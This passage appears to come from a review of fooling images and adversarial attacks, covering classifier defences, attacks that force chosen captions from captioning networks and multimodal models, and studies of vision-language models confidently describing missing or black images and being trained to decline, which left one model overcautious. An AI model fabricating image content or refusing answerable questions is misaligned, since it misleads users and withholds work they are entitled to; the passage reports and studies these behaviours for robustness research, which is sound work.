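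People recognised metamers from the early stages of a network, which look much like the original photograph. For all ten standard image classifiers tested, recognition fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones. Many of these images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no detectable pattern. Networks that learn without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained to rely less on texture, which is hard to explain by texture alone.

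Training the networks on adversarial examples made their metamers much easier to recognise, although people still recognised them less well than photographs. A rule that favoured smooth images also helped, but less. Feather and colleagues point out that having only 16 categories to choose from makes people seem better at recognising badly distorted images than they are. But showing an image for 300 milliseconds tests quick recognition, and gives little evidence of whether someone could see the likeness after hearing the answer.

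Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones people recognised. Some of this correlation must come from the early stages, whose metamers are nearly copies of photographs that everyone can recognise. The Bristol group, by contrast, found that agreement among ten networks did not help people, but its images were all evolved patterns, with the obvious pictures removed.

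### Photographs that people stop recognising

The distorted photographs that Borji made in 2026 have to match the original only in the network's label, not in its internal activity. For a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$, he looks for an image $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\ge\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y$$

where $f$ gives the network's label and $\epsilon$ is a minimum distance. Each step changes the image in the direction that raises confidence in $y$. If the result is closer to the photograph than $\epsilon$, the method pushes it back out to that distance. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, with colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of 16 means that a value typically differs from the original by about 0.29.

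The five people in his pilot sorted such pictures into ten categories and had a "cannot tell" button. They also saw photographs with random noise added at the same distance. ResNet-18, the network used to make the images, gave the right label to all of them with nearly full confidence.

| Distance from the photograph | People correct | People answering "cannot tell" | People correct with random noise instead |
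|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 81% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 8% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 5% |

The gap is very wide at the largest distance, but that row is based on 12 judgements, one of them correct. The pilot is also too small to show whether people find these images harder or easier than equally strong random noise.

Borji used CLIP as a substitute for a larger group of viewers. At the largest distance on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 24%, compared with 33% on ImageNet pictures (chance was 10% for both). CLIP is a doubtful substitute, though. At a distance of 8 on CIFAR-10, it got 66% of the altered images right, compared with 37% for people, and 17% of the noisy ones, compared with 44% for people. The "cannot tell" button may explain people's lower score on the altered images, but it cannot explain their much higher score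 on the noisy ones.

A fooling image built from a blank canvas never contained the target object, so the network's label is wrong. Borji's images begin as photographs of real objects, and the network's label is still the right one for the original photograph. Its confidence might therefore rest partly on traces of the object that people can no longer use. VGG-11, a separately trained network, still gave the right label to 48.5% of the CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 16, compared with 14.5% of the equally noisy photographs. That could mean that traces of the object survived, or that the gradient steps added new features that VGG-11 also responds to, as they do in an ordinary fooling image. Running the same procedure with a wrong label as the target would help separate these explanations, because the photograph would contain no object of that class to leave traces.

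## Attempts to make classifiers reject fooling images

A defence that rejects existing fooling images can still fail against new ones. The harder test is an adaptive attack, which searches for new fooling images while taking the defence into account. Most defences have failed some version of this test, and the proofs available for a few cover only some of the images a search could find.

### An extra class for fooling images

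ImageNet classifiers have no output for "none of these", so an obvious remedy is to add one. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in 2015 with CPPN patterns:

1. Evolve patterns that fool the current network.
2. Put them in the training set as one extra class and train a new network on the enlarged set.
3. Repeat with the new network, adding its fooling images to the same extra class.

Half of the added patterns came from the last generation of an evolutionary run and half from the first, before the search had improved them much.

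Retraining with the extra class did not protect LeNet. The class began with 6,000 patterns and grew by 1,000 a round, until it made up about a quarter of the training set. The original network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns was 99.99%. The medians for the fourteen retrained networks ranged from 72.52% to 99.97%, with no steady decline. Only two were below 97%, and each time the next network's median was above 97% again. The extra class did not harm accuracy on ordinary digits, of which the retrained networks still misread only about 1%.

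On ImageNet, a single round of retraining seemed to work. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterns, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class, because a smaller number had not helped. A new search against the retrained AlexNet produced images with a median score of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the retrained AlexNet 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the extra class. It had learned to detect the CPPN style, whether or not people could recognise the picture. The first-generation patterns probably encouraged this, because they had the CPPN style but had undergone little selection for high scores. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that LeNet gained less because CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They report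 only CPPN searches against the retrained AlexNet, so it might still have been easy to fool with static or by following the gradient.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea again in 2025 with 10,000 training images in the extra class. The table gives the median confidence that new searches reached before and after retraining.

| Network | Search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN, 2015 budget | 90.81% | 83.97% |
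| AlexNet | Direct, larger budget | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN, 2015 budget | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct, larger budget | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, 2015 budget | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct, larger budget | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

Retraining had a large effect in only one case, ResNet-50 against evolved static, and even there the search still succeeded by the paper's criterion for 35.4% of classes. ViT-B/16 barely changed. The SPOOF rows are not directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues allowed SPOOF 50,000 queries per class before retraining and 150,000 after. They show that an attacker with enough queries can still fool the retrained classifiers, but not how much retraining slowed the attack.

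The AlexNet results seem to conflict with those of 2015. With a similar number of fooling images and the same kind of search, the median fell by 76 points in 2015 but by 7 in 2025. The most likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network for about ten days. A final layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute, so it can't learn a new one for the CPPN style. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that retraining "offers no meaningful resilience" is therefore fair for retraining the final layer, but they didn't test training a whole new network.

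### Several networks at once

Many fooling images lose their high score on a second network, so checking images with several networks might help reject them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN patterns to raise the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a slight variant of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. These images fooled all three networks, because an average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network even if the other two give 100%.

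The ensemble's median score over all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for AlexNet alone after 5,000 generations. The ensemble made fooling harder, but the median doesn't show how much the three networks disagreed. Two networks at 98% and one near zero would average about 65%. Using the lowest of the three scores instead of the average would be a stricter test, but the 2015 paper does not include one.

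### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection gives each image a familiarity score and does not label images that score below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied the simplest score, the highest softmax probability. It works moderately well on unfamiliar photographs, because nobody has chosen them for their scores. But a search for a fooling image raises this probability and can continue until the image passes the threshold.

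The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the logits $f_k(x)$ before softmax. With the sign chosen so that familiar images score high, it is

$$S(x)=\ln\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The two earlier examples of 99% confidence in "lion", with lion logits of 20 and −5, have energy scores of about 20 and −5. The score can therefore catch an image that reached 99% only because the search pushed the other logits down. But a search can also raise the lion logit, which raises the energy score too.

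Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed a detector with fooling images in mind. They objected that a confidence threshold rejects uncertain predictions, which is not the same as rejecting unknown things. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, looks at the whole pattern of logits. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, whereas a fooling image may raise only the target's. OpenMax works as follows:

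1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution (a standard model for extreme values) to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, use these distributions to estimate how likely it is to be an outlier for each of its top few classes. Lower those classes' scores accordingly and give a probability to "unknown".

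OpenMax accepts a fooling image only if it has a high logit for its target class and plausible logits for the other 999 classes. Bendale and Boult hoped that any image meeting these constraints would also look like the target class to people.

*Adversarial Robustness* (2017) tested GoogLeNet with softmax and with OpenMax. OpenMax did better against images that targeted a class directly. When the search instead aimed for the average logit vector that OpenMax uses for the class, the two were equally vulnerable to both unrecognisable images and adversarial examples. This is less surprising given that the search has to match 1,000 logits and can adjust about 150,000 colour values to do so. Feather and colleagues' metamers, which look like noise but reproduce a photograph's activity at a late stage of a network, rely on the same imbalance.

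Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2019, trains a classifier on its classes as usual. It also trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over those classes when given anything from a large, varied collection of other images. Unlike training with an extra "fooling" class, this method needs no fooling images.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tested whether images close to noise could fool outlier exposure and other detectors. For each dataset, they took 200 images of pure noise and followed the gradient to find the highest-scoring image within a set distance of each. They checked that no training or test picture lay within that distance of the noise. The attack succeeded if the image they found scored above the median for real test pictures, which is a sensible threshold for a fooling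 image. The table gives some results for CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that a random real picture scores as more familiar than a random noise image, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | AUC, plain noise | AUC, optimised noise | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 96.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Average of five networks | 96.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Distance in the second-to-last layer | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
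| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ACET | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |

Four of these five detectors recognised plain noise almost perfectly but failed completely on noise optimised by a search. They also failed every time or nearly every time on the other four datasets. Meinke and Hein did not ask people what they saw in the optimised images, but an image that starts as noise and stays close to it is unlikely to look like a truck.

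The exception, ACET, comes from the same 2018 paper by Hein and colleagues as the ReLU theorem. During training, it attacks each unfamiliar image and then lowers the network's confidence on the attacked image. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained it for CIFAR-10 and attacked photographs of house numbers, changing each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack reduced the AUC from 99.3% to 4.6%.

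The different starting images must explain part of the difference, but the attack was also stronger. ACET makes confidence so flat around unfamiliar images that the gradient can be exactly zero, which stops a search that follows the gradient. Meinke and colleagues added a search that needs no gradient, and started their gradient searches from several points, including a lower-contrast copy of the picture. An attack on such a network may therefore fail because of a flaw in the attack.

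### Guarantees of low confidence

A proof avoids that problem, because it covers every search at once. Meinke and Hein's own classifier, CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), combines an ordinary network with two density models. One, $\hat p(x\mid i)$, estimates how common an image $x$ is among pictures of the kind the classifier is for. The other, $\hat p(x\mid o)$, does the same for all other pictures. If there are $M$ classes and $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of other pictures to relevant ones, the confidence in class $y$ is

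$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat p(y\mid x,i)\,\hat p(x\mid i)+\frac{\lambda}{M}\,\hat p(x\mid o)}{\hat p(x\mid i)+\lambda\,\hat p(x\mid o)}$$

where $\hat p(y\mid x,i)$ is the network's softmax output. The formula trusts the network to the extent that the image looks relevant, and otherwise gives every class $1/M$. Because the softmax output can't exceed 1, it follows that

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\le\frac{1}{M}\left(1+\frac{M-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\hat p(x\mid i)}{\hat p(x\mid o)}\right)$$

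With ten classes and $\lambda=1$, an image that is 90 times as common among other pictures as among relevant ones gets at most 11% for any class, even if the network's softmax output is 99.99%.

To get a guarantee far from the data, the ratio of densities has to shrink with distance. Meinke and Hein built each density model from 100 Gaussian bumps and kept every bump in the "other" model wider than every bump in the "relevant" one. In the simplest case, with one bump each and a shared centre, widths $\sigma<\theta$ and distance $r$ from the centre, the ratio is

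$$\frac{\hat p(x\mid i)}{\hat p(x\mid o)}=A\,\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{\theta^2}\right)\right)$$

for some constant $A$, and it falls towards zero as $r$ grows. Their theorem covers the full model. For any $\epsilon>0$, it gives a distance from the training images beyond which no class gets more than $(1+\epsilon)/M$. A related result bounds the confidence over a whole ball around an image. The noise attacks all took place inside such balls, so they could not succeed against CCU, and the comparison with other detectors favoured it in that respect. CCU cost little accuracy, with an error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10 compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network.

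The guarantee depends on the quality of the density models, and a hundred Gaussian bumps describe photographs poorly. Meinke and Hein chose them because better image models gave no control over density far from the data. Their measure of distance also gives more weight to directions in which the training pictures vary little. Photographs have relatively little fine grain, so static counts as very distant. Smooth CPPN patterns probably count as much closer, which would make the bound weaker for them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) criticises CCU more generally for giving no meaningful guarantee for images that resemble the training data, and only a weak one against small changes to every pixel.

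That paper's alternative, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation. This method takes the lowest and highest value each pixel could have after a small change, calculates the lowest and highest value of every unit in the next layer, and continues to the output. This gives a proven upper limit on the confidence after any such change. The limits are too loose to be useful in deep networks, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow network, which reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

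Meinke and colleagues avoided this loss in 2021 with ProoD, which leaves the classifier alone and applies the bounds to a small separate network. That network estimates $\hat p(i\mid x)$, the probability that an image is relevant at all. For $K$ classes and every image $x'$ within a small distance of $x$,

$$\max_{x'}\hat p(y\mid x')\le\frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'}\hat p(i\mid x')+\frac{1}{K}$$

With nine classes, if the small network's output never goes above 10% in that neighbourhood, the classifier's confidence never goes above 20%. ProoD was tested on ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal, with flowers and aircraft as the unfamiliar images. The attacks again changed each colour value by at most 0.01.

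| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC, flowers | Flowers, attacked | AUC, aircraft | Aircraft, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.34% | 92.3% | 0.5% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 97.10% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| ProoD | 97.25% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 99.8% | 67.9% |

The proof guarantees a score under attack of at least 57.5% for flowers and 67.4% for aircraft, so a cleverer attack of the same size could not do much more damage. Both figures are modest, since guessing gives 50%. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method, including theirs, can usefully limit how many attacked images get past a threshold that accepts 95% of relevant pictures.

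The size limit on ProoD's bound is a bigger problem for fooling images. The bound covers only small changes to a given picture, whereas SPOOF can change a colour value from black to full brightness and repeat this a thousand times. A second proof shows that ProoD's confidence tends to $1/K$ as an image is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, but, like the ReLU theorem, it concerns numbers far beyond the range of pixel values. Neither proof rules out a fooling image within that range.

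### Modelling how likely an image is

In 2015 Nguyen and colleagues suggested lowering a classifier's confidence when $p(x)$ is low. When generative models became good enough to try this, the first results were discouraging. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. Glow is a flow, a type of model that computes an exact density for any image. They compared its densities for unseen CIFAR-10 pictures with its densities for pictures of house numbers from SVHN.

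They measured density in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, a gap of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. Glow therefore assigned a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture, the kind it had trained on.

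The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and with other pairs of datasets, although a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. This is a problem for the 2015 proposal, because a black square with scattered dots is about as simple as an image can be, and a model with this bias might well rate SPOOF's images above photographs. Static is not simple and would be easier to reject. Both of these are predictions, since Nalisnick and colleagues compared datasets of ordinary pictures.

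An image can have a high density without being typical. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every random sample lies about 55 units from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed rejecting inputs whose density is either too high or too low. This caught several of the datasets that the simpler test had missed. However, an attacker has to match only one more number to pass it, and OpenMax failed even though attackers had to match a thousand.

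Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used generative models as the classifier itself, and cited fooling images as a motivation. They trained a separate model of $p(x\mid y)$ for each of the ten digits and compared how well each explained a new image. On its own, this does not prevent high confidence in nonsense, because Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio between the classes. Schott and colleagues therefore added a constant $\eta$ to every class:

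$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c\left(e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta\right)}$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is (a lower bound on) the log-likelihood of the image under class $y$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. In the earlier example of lions and motorcycles, with $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$, the photograph, with densities of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$, still gets 99.9% for "lion". The smear of static, with densities of $10^{-36}$ and $10^{-40}$, drops from 99.99% to 50%, because $\eta$ is far larger than both densities.

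Adding the same kind of offset to an ordinary convolutional network did not help with unrecognisable images. An ordinary network's logits don't measure how well each class explains the image, so they need not all be small for a nonsense image. The generative classifier is also slow, because for every image and every digit it tries 8,000 random starting points and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. Handwritten digits are a much smaller problem than ImageNet.

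### Diffusion models and recent detectors

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have made generative classifiers practical for larger pictures. To classify an image $x$, one adds noise $\varepsilon$ to it, asks the model to predict that noise given each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2$$

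where $x_t$ is the image with an amount of noise set by $t$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The rule compares labels with one another, so it has the weakness that Schott and colleagues' offset was meant to fix. An image can have a large error under every label and still have a clear winner. Rejecting it would take a limit on the error itself, and that would be another likelihood test, with the risks that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

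A more common use of diffusion models is purification, which adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation and that adaptive attacks have got past it. Purification also uses fresh noise each time, which can disrupt an attacker's gradients and make the defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which robustness fell to 16.8% once the testers controlled the randomness.

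Those results concern adversarial examples, where purification has a recognisable picture to restore. Given static, which contains no such picture, the model would presumably produce something more natural-looking, and the classifier would then label that. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that classifiers built on a diffusion model show good robustness without being trained on attacks, but this result also concerns small changes to images that have a correct label.

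Detectors have become more robust to attack, though they started from very low scores. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector based on CLIP scored 86.5% on ordinary outliers and 0.3% under attack. RODEO's own method, which exposes the detector to outliers adapted to the task, scored 83.7% on ordinary outliers and 63.5% under attack. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to argue that training has to include attacks on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, because making a classifier's labels robust is not enough.

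*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tests detectors with attacks that optimise the detector's own score using full access to its gradients, the kind of attack that matters most for fooling images. But these attacks start from existing pictures and change them by a limited amount $\epsilon$. A search that starts from a blank canvas has no such limit, so a detector that withstands these attacks may still accept the images SPOOF produces.

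## How captioning networks can be fooled

A captioning network can be fooled by the same kind of search that fools a classifier, even though it can write an almost unlimited number of sentences instead of picking from a fixed list of labels. The search for a fooling image needs only a score that it can raise, and a captioning network provides one for any sentence.

### Where a caption's score comes from

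A captioning network has two parts. The image encoder, often a pretrained classifier without its last layer, turns the image $x$ into a list of features. The language decoder uses those features to predict each next word. To score a given caption $s_1,\dots,s_N$, one feeds it in word by word, notes the probability of each next word and adds up the logarithms:

$$\log p(s\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},x)$$

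A certain word adds zero and an unlikely word adds a large negative number, so the best possible score is zero.

Suppose that in the made-up caption "a dog is sitting on top of a red car", seven of the ten words are easy to guess from the words before them and get a probability of 0.9 whatever the image shows. The other three, "dog", "red" and "car", get only 0.02 each if nothing in the image supports them. The score is then $7\ln 0.9+3\ln 0.02\approx-12.5$. If the image raises those three words to 0.9 as well, the score becomes $10\ln 0.9\approx-1.05$. Evidence in the image for only three words has raised the probability of the whole caption from about 1 in 260,000 to 35%.

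Even −12.5 is far better than chance. A decoder that gave each of 10,000 words the same probability would score the caption at −92. Learned patterns of English therefore account for about 80 points of the improvement, and the image accounts for the last 11.4. According to *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026), each new word from current models similarly depends on language habits and the preceding text as well as on the image.

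A fooling image only has to supply those 11.4 points. Each of the three words needs its logit to rise by about 6.1 relative to the rest of the vocabulary, whereas in a classifier whose 1,000 logits start out equal, one class needs a lead of 11.5 to reach 99%. One set of features has to support all three words, which may be difficult, but those features need not come from a picture of a dog on a car. In this example the score doesn't depend on whether the image shows the dog on the car, because each word of "is sitting on top of" gets 0.9 regardless.

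### Scoring a caption and writing it

A captioning network can give a high score to an attacker's caption that it would not write itself. When it scores a caption, the decoder rates each word as a continuation of the supplied words before it. It rates "red car" as a continuation of "a dog is sitting on top of a", even if it would never have started with a dog. When it writes a caption, it continues from the words it has already picked, in the simplest case the most probable word at each step. Suppose a search raises the probability of "dog" to 0.3 while "cat" is at 0.4. The caption about the dog scores only 1.1 points less than it would with "dog" at 0.9, but a network that picks the most probable word will write about a cat.

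A caption can also score poorly even if the network chose the most probable word at every step. With a large vocabulary, the most probable word can have a probability of only 0.1. A caption of ten such words would score −23, which is worse than the caption about the dog scored without help from the image.

### Attacks that start from photographs

Most early attacks on captioning networks aimed to control what the network writes. The best known is Show-and-Fool. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it on a captioning network called Show-and-Tell. They took 1,000 photographs from MS COCO, a collection of captioned pictures. For each one, they used a caption the network had written for another photograph as the target. This ensured that the network could produce the target sentence.

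If $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, the attack reduces

$$\sum_t\max\left\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k\neq s_t}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(s_t)}\right\}$$

plus a penalty for changing the photograph. The difference inside the brackets is negative once the target word is ahead of every rival. When its lead reaches $\epsilon$, the search gains nothing more from that word and works on the others. Chen and colleagues mostly used $\epsilon=1$, which makes the target word at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. They also tried raising the log score directly, with similar results.

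The network wrote the exact target caption for 95.8% of the altered photographs. The changes were tiny, typically about half a brightness level per colour value. When the researchers specified three keywords and left the rest of the sentence to the network, 96.0% of the attacks succeeded. For one altered photograph of a cake, the network wrote a caption about a dog and a cat playing with a frisbee.

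Fooling the encoder as a classifier was much less effective. Chen and colleagues used two standard attacks that always made Inception-v3, the type of classifier Show-and-Tell uses as its encoder, choose the target label. Even with larger changes to the images, the target appeared in the caption in only 22.4% of cases with one attack and 34.5% with the other. These figures include loose matches, such as "food" for "broccoli".

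Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, offer a convincing explanation. The decoder reads a hidden layer of the encoder, not its class scores, so an attack can change the label without giving the decoder the features it needs. Their own attack works on the hidden layer. It alters a source photograph so that the layer's activity $\phi_j$ resembles its activity for a target photograph $x_t$, by reducing

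$$\lVert\phi_j(x+p)-\phi_j(x_t)\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the change. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the decoder. If the match were perfect, the decoder would receive the same input from both photographs and would have to give them the same captions.

The same reasoning applies to Feather and colleagues' noise-like metamers. A captioning network that took its image features from a stage where a metamer matches its photograph would presumably describe both the same way.

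In 2019, Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, fixed the words at some positions and left the others free. The probability of such a partial caption is a sum over every way of filling the gaps. If $O$ is the set of fixed positions and $H$ the set of free ones,

$$P(s_O\mid x)=\sum_{s_H}P(s_O,s_H\mid x)$$

Three gaps in a caption allow a trillion combinations from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so their first method kept only the three most likely words for each gap. They tested it on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioning network that can focus on different parts of the image for different words. The attack succeeded for 99.26% of complete captions but only 56.04% of captions with three gaps.

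Gaps in a caption do not make the network harder to fool, because Xu and colleagues made each partial caption by deleting words from a complete one, so any image that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial one. The lower figure for partial captions must therefore come from the search. Their second method, which looked for the best way to fill the gaps instead of adding up many ways, reached 75.26% on the same task.

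Attacks can also carry over from one captioning network to another, although this takes larger changes to the image. Chen and colleagues tested images made for Show-and-Tell on Show-Attend-and-Tell. They compared captions using BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 1. The most transferable images differed from the originals by about five brightness levels per colour value, ten times as much as in the main experiment. The second network's captions for these images scored 0.245 against the target captions. For the unaltered photographs, the two networks' captions scored 0.352 against each other, which is a reasonable estimate of the best score an attack could achieve.

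All these attacks start from recognisable photographs and try to keep them recognisable, so they produce adversarial examples rather than fooling images. Newer work often does the same. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025) uses a diffusion model to force chosen responses from multimodal models while limiting the distortion of a clean image. But the photograph matters only because the attacks penalise changes to it. Without that penalty, the search could start from noise and try to raise the same caption's score. Nguyen and colleagues encountered fooling images in 2016 when they generated pictures from captions.

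### What vision-language models do with empty images

Today's vision-language models combine an image encoder with a large language model and can answer questions as well as write captions. They still produce text one word at a time, so the same formula scores their answers, with the question included among the preceding words. A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" makes an answer that names a fracture likely before the model has processed any image.

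In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions of this kind to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying an image. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a "mirage".

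A blank image, unlike a missing one, gives the encoder something to process. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave all-black images to nine models with public weights and asked each 1,000 questions. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or said that the image was blank in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave a definite answer in 72%. Newer models did better, but larger models of the same generation did worse. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL made up an answer even though the black image had clearly affected its word probabilities in 25.5% of cases, compared with 40.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

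For every model, including those that made up answers, a simple linear classifier could tell from the internal activity whether the image was black or a real photograph, with at least 99% accuracy. This is an easy distinction, but the result shows that the information was available to the decoder. Hong and Quan do not claim that the models use it when they answer.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including commercial ones. A third of their unusable images were black, and the rest were real pictures unrelated to the question. Their published rates are shares of all the inputs, a quarter of which were suitable images, so a model that never declined could score at most 75%. The table converts the rates to shares of the unusable images.

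| Model | Answers when told to answer directly | Accepts the image when told to check it first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99% | 81% |

The prompt may partly explain the alarming results in the first column. It left little room for an objection, because it asked for an answer with "no explanation", and for a single letter if the question was multiple choice. In the study described below, Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 89.9%. The second column shows that the stronger models can usually spot an unsuitable image when asked to check, but Gemma3-4B, a much smaller model, mostly can't.

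Prompts also affect whether models decline unanswerable questions about ordinary images. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three vision-language models almost never declined such questions under standard prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to reason first and allowed to abstain, it declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions on one benchmark and 82.8% on another.

### Why training permits made-up answers

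Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the training loss, which is the negative of the log score averaged over the training answers. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images entirely. The difference in loss between them is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

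The right-hand side is the average amount of information that the image $V$ provides about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If the answers can be nearly predicted from the questions alone, this amount is small and training only weakly favours a model that uses the image. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model's response to such images does not affect the loss.

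Models can answer many questions on common visual benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues found that four commercial models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six such benchmarks when the images were missing. They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat the multimodal models and human radiologists on the held-out test. These results support the premise of Ahmed and colleagues' argument, although that argument explains why training does not correct a model that ignores images, not why a particular model starts to ignore them.

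Ahmed and colleagues then trained models to decline. Each question appeared once with its proper image, once with a black image and twice with wrong images, and the correct response to the last three was a refusal. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.9% of the questions about black images as though it could see what they asked about. Afterwards the rate was 0.4%, averaged over four training runs. For wrong images of the right general kind, such as another patient's X-ray, it fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. The model also became too cautious, and the share of proper images for which it declined to answer rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. (An automatic judge produced these figures, and a check against human labels suggests that it overestimates how often models make things up.)

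The models learned to reject the kinds of image added to their training set, much as the AlexNet retrained in 2015 had learned to reject the CPPN style. When Ahmed and colleagues added only black images, the model stopped answering questions about black images but still answered 91.6% of questions paired with the wrong image.

### Made-up answers and fooling images

When a model confidently reports a fracture in a black square, the square isn't the cause of the answer. A different question about the same square would get a different answer, and the model might well have reported the fracture with no image at all. The square is therefore not a fooling image, even though nobody can see a fracture in it and the answer may score highly.

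A quantity that Ahmed and colleagues define, the evidence advantage, separates the two cases. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$, it is

$$\log p(a\mid q,x)-\log p(a\mid q,\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is a blank image. For the black square it is zero by definition, however confident the answer. For a fooling image it should be large, as it would be for a real picture of the target. In the example of the dog and the car, it is the 11.4 points that the image has to supply, if a blank image leaves the three content words at 0.02.

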